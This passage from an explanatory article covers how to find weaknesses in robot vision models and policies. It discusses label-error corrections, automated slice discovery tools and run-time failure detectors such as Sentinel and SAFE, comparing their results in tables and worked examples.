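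Even if the classifier labels 100 copies correctly, it could still mislabel up to 3% of all such copies, at 95% confidence. An optimiser like those used in adversarial training might find the mislabelled ones. The team should also test around correctly classified frames, since a tiny region of errors will rarely contain a test frame.

All these tests can miss a constant bias if the labels share it. Suppose the camera on a line-following robot points slightly to one side, and people label each picture by whether the line is left or right of the image centre. The training and test labels then have the same offset as the camera, so the network can score 100% while the robot drives 4 centimetres beside the line. Measuring the robot's distance from the line with a tape measure would reveal the problem in one run, because that measurement depends on neither the camera nor the labels.

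### When the condition labels are wrong

Splitting results by condition requires somebody to label the conditions in each image, which takes a lot of work for a large collection. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao et al., 2025) automates this step. Safety experts list the relevant conditions, such as how much of a pedestrian is hidden. CLIP, a model that matches images to phrases, then labels each image, and a search program looks for combinations of conditions with high error rates.

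CLIP makes mistakes too, especially when a pedestrian is dark, distant or partly hidden, and these mistakes can hide a weakness in the classifier. Suppose a labelling program flags 40 of the mower's frames as glare, but only 20 of them show it. If the classifier is wrong in half of all glare frames and in no others, it makes 10 errors in the 40 flagged frames. Its error rate in glare then appears to be 25% instead of 50%.

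Gannamaneni and colleagues derived a correction for this. In its simplest form,

true error rate = [N·a − (1 − P)·b] / (P + N − 1),

where a is the error rate in the flagged frames and b the rate in the rest. P is the share of flagged frames that really show glare, and N is the share of unflagged frames that really do not. A team can estimate P and N by checking a sample by hand. Here a is 25%, b is 10/960, P is 0.5 and N is 940/960, and the formula gives the correct answer of 50%.

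The simple formula assumes that the classifier fails equally often whether or not the labelling program recognised the condition. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this assumption does not always hold. If strong glare is easier for the program to recognise and also makes images harder to classify, the formula will overestimate the average error rate in glare.

### Searching for failing groups automatically

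A team may not think of the right conditions in advance, so slice discovery methods search the test results for groups of inputs on which a network does badly. *CB-SLICE* does this for networks that first predict concepts a person can understand and then use them to choose a label. It clusters the misclassified images by their concept predictions and identifies the concepts that most affect which cluster an image belongs to.

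*GH-ESD* starts with descriptions instead of clusters. A language model proposes situations that might cause errors, such as a bicycle lying on the ground, and adds others based on descriptions of the test images. A vision-language model then scores how well each object fits each situation. The method keeps a situation only if errors become more common as the score rises. In one test it kept "dumpsters that visually resemble trucks" but rejected very distant cars, where errors showed no consistent trend.

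The main problem with such searches is false alarms. If the mower's 20 errors are scattered at random, any given group of 40 frames has only a 0.7% chance of containing four or more. But if a program checks 100 unrelated groups of that size, the chance that at least one will contain four or more is nearly 50%. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) warned that chance produces many apparent problem groups in small samples, and compared statistical corrections for it.

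GH-ESD reduces the number of false leads considerably. Its developers compared it with HiBug2, a method that searches combinations of tags, on a collection of images in which experts had marked the failing groups:

| Method | Groups reported | Share related to an expert's group | Share of experts' groups found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GH-ESD | 102 | 74% | 90% |
| HiBug2 | 3,666 | 36% | 71% |

An engineer would have to rule out about 27 false leads from GH-ESD and about 2,350 from HiBug2. GH-ESD would probably do worse on a real robot than in this test, because its developers replaced every wrong prediction outside the experts' groups with a correct one, which removed the scattered errors that can create false groups. They also used the same language model to propose situations and to judge whether the results matched the experts' groups.

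A correctly identified group of errors can guide retraining, though. After GH-ESD identified bicycles partly hidden by a person as a weakness, retraining an object detector with more weight on such images raised its average precision for bicycles from 27.2% to 33.6%, compared with 28.6% after ordinary retraining on bicycle images.

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people draw correct conclusions from slice discovery tools. They showed 15 computer science students groups of images from two of these tools, along with random selections of misclassified images. For each group, the students described where they thought the network did badly. The researchers then measured the network's accuracy on new images that fitted the description. They counted the description as correct if accuracy on these images was more than 20 percentage points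 lower than on that type of object overall.

With the two tools, 61% of the descriptions were correct (73% with one and 49% with the other), compared with 35% with random selections. Only the better tool had a statistically significant advantage over random selection.

Even when at least 15 of the 20 images shown fitted the student's description, the description identified a real weakness 60% of the time, about the same as overall. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the tools pick out the failures within a group and so misrepresent the rest of it. Suppose half of the mower's 1,000 frames show shaded grass, and 12 of the 20 errors are among them. A tool that displays those 12 together will make shade look like a problem, although the error rate in shade is only 2.4%. CB-SLICE carries this risk because it clusters only misclassified images.

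Describing a group more narrowly does not confirm a weakness either. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026), an audit of language models, used a search to find a group defined by two properties that had an 88% error rate. Adding a third property raised the rate to 95%. The paper treats such groups as candidates and warns that a long combination of properties is not evidence that each one helps explain the errors. A mower team could test a suspected weakness in glare by recording new frames under those conditions and checking whether the high error rate recurs.

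These searches are designed to find conditional errors. They will not find a constant bias that affects every group equally, or transient errors that share no condition. They also cannot find weaknesses in conditions missing from the test set, such as snow if the team never recorded any.

### Watching for failure while the robot runs

A run-time detector monitors a working robot and raises an alarm when failure seems likely. What it can catch depends mainly on what it observes:

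| What the detector observes | Errors it can catch | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the input | Conditional errors in unfamiliar conditions | Errors on familiar inputs, including a bias in the training labels |
| Disagreement between models | Transient errors, and conditional errors that the models do not share | Errors that all the models learned from the same data |
| Consistency of successive outputs | Errors that come and go between cycles | A steady mistake, whether conditional or a constant bias |
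| Progress on the task | Persistent errors that visibly stall the task | Brief errors that do harm at once |

The mower's glare errors show the limits of a consistency check. If 20 wrong labels alternate with 20 correct ones, the label changes 39 times in two seconds, which a simple counter would detect. If the wrong labels form one run, the label changes at most twice, and the counter would not raise an alarm.

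*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) presents Sentinel, a detector that checks both whether a policy's actions are consistent over time and whether the robot is making progress on its task. The policy predicts a chunk of actions at a time, but the robot carries out only the first few before the policy predicts the next chunk. Consecutive chunks therefore overlap in time, so Sentinel can compare their actions for the same moments.

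The policy is partly random, so one chunk of actions might pass an obstacle on the left while another passes it on the right. Sentinel samples many chunks at each step and measures the distance between the old and new distributions. It adds up these distances over the run and raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold. The team set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the sums from successful runs, so they needed no examples of failure.

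For the progress check, a vision-language model receives a video of the run so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit. It judges whether the robot is failing. Its responses took 14 seconds on average, which is acceptable for a stalled robot but too slow to prevent a collision.

In a simulated task, two robots had to close a box, and some of the boxes had unfamiliar sizes. Most failures involved erratic movements. The results over familiar and unfamiliar boxes were:

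| Detector | Failed runs detected | Successful runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 99% | 6% |
| Progress | 77% | 9% |
| Both | 100% | 13% |

The consistency check did much worse in another set of simulated tests, where the failures were mostly steady. It detected only 44% of failures, because the policy often carried out a wrong plan consistently. Adding the progress check raised this to 93%, but also caused false alarms in another 7% of successful runs. An alarm from the progress check alone suggests that the mistake is more likely to be steady than erratic.

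On a physical robot pushing a chair, Sentinel detected all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. Ten failures are too few to rule out a long-run miss rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. The alarm threshold was also based on only ten successful runs. Even if it were set at the highest of the ten scores, it would raise a false alarm in about one in eleven new successful runs on average.

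Disagreement was a weaker signal of failure in these experiments. Running several separately trained versions of a large policy takes a lot of computation, so researchers often compare several outputs from one model instead. In the box task, variation among these outputs revealed only 26% of failures. Varied outputs do not always mean that a policy will fail, since it may have two good ways around an obstacle, and a policy can also be consistently wrong.

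### Learning from failed runs

A detector can also learn to recognise failure from a policy's internal features, the numbers from which the policy computes its actions. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on these features from vision-language-action policies. Each training run had only one label, success or failure, so nobody had to mark when it went wrong. The simpler of two versions scores each step from 0 to 1 and adds up the scores over the run.

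The team tested the detectors on tasks that were absent from their training. The measure was the probability that a failed run scores higher than a successful one, with 50% equivalent to guessing. For the best method of each type, the averages over the simulated tests were:

| Signal | Average on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Learned from outcomes (Gu and colleagues) | 78.0% |
| Distance from earlier successful and failed runs | 73.9% |
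| Consistency of successive outputs | 73.7% |
| Variation among ten sampled actions | 70.8% |
| Policy's confidence in its own outputs | 61.6% |

The averages are not fully comparable, because some methods did not work with every policy. The new detector averaged 79.5% on the three tests that the consistency check covered. That check, which used ten samples, was slightly better than the detector with one policy, and the variation in gripper commands was slightly better with another. The consistency check might have done better with more samples, since its original version used 256.

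The learned detector takes less than a millisecond per step, while drawing ten action samples slowed two of the policies by factors of about 1.5 and 2.2. The detector can in principle catch any kind of error that led to failure in its training runs, including a steady mistake. But it may miss a new type of failure that leaves the policy's internal features looking normal, such as one caused by a camera knocked out of place.

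Gu and colleagues set their alarm threshold with a method that limits the share of successful runs that trigger a false alarm, provided that new runs resemble those used to set it. They set the threshold on familiar tasks and tested it on new ones, so the limit is not strictly guaranteed on the new tasks.

A detector can rank situations very well and still raise too many alarms. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) covered part of the camera image with a black rectangle in five simulated tasks, which reduced OpenVLA's success rate from 57% to 17%. They then trained a simple classifier on the activity of one OpenVLA layer to recognise the last steps before a failure.

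Within failed runs, the classifier scored a step shortly before the failure higher than an earlier step 97.2% of the time. The actions that the policy chose for slightly altered copies of an image differed more at the later step 49.6% of the time, no better than guessing. When the camera image jittered instead, the rate for the classifier, which was not retrained, fell to 68.9%.

Yet the same classifier averaged 3.32 separate warnings per run on normal images. Mahato and Ren set the threshold at the 95th percentile of single-step scores, so false alarms accumulated over each run. Agia and colleagues avoided this by setting their threshold on the score for a whole run.

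The 97.2% is also generous, because the training and test runs shared tasks, starting positions and a random seed. Steps before a failure come late in a run, so the classifier may partly have detected how far the task had progressed. Puzzlingly, the policy failed in 43 of 100 runs with normal images but in none of 100 runs with altered colours.

### Why the outcome should decide

Any detector that looks for unusual inputs can err because, as Mahato and Ren point out, an unusual observation may be harmless and a familiar one may precede a failure. In the box task, the policy closed 41% of the unfamiliar boxes, but three novelty-based detectors raised an alarm in all of those successful runs. They detected every failure only because they raised an alarm in every run with these boxes.

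Novelty can still be a useful signal. In a different simulated task, Agia and colleagues found that a novelty detector performed well because unfamiliar states happened to coincide with failure. They could learn this only by comparing alarms with outcomes, so a detector should be scored on how many failed runs it catches, how many successful runs it interrupts and how much time it leaves to act. Timing matters because late interventions rescue fewer runs, as Wu and colleagues found.

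Judging by outcomes does not require training on failures. Gu and colleagues collected 30 failed runs for each of 13 tasks on a real robot arm, which is feasible when failure means dropping an object but not when it means hitting a pedestrian. When failures are that dangerous, a team can set thresholds using successful runs and test the detector on simulated failures. The team may also accept many false alarms if the robot can stop safely, which a car in traffic often cannot.
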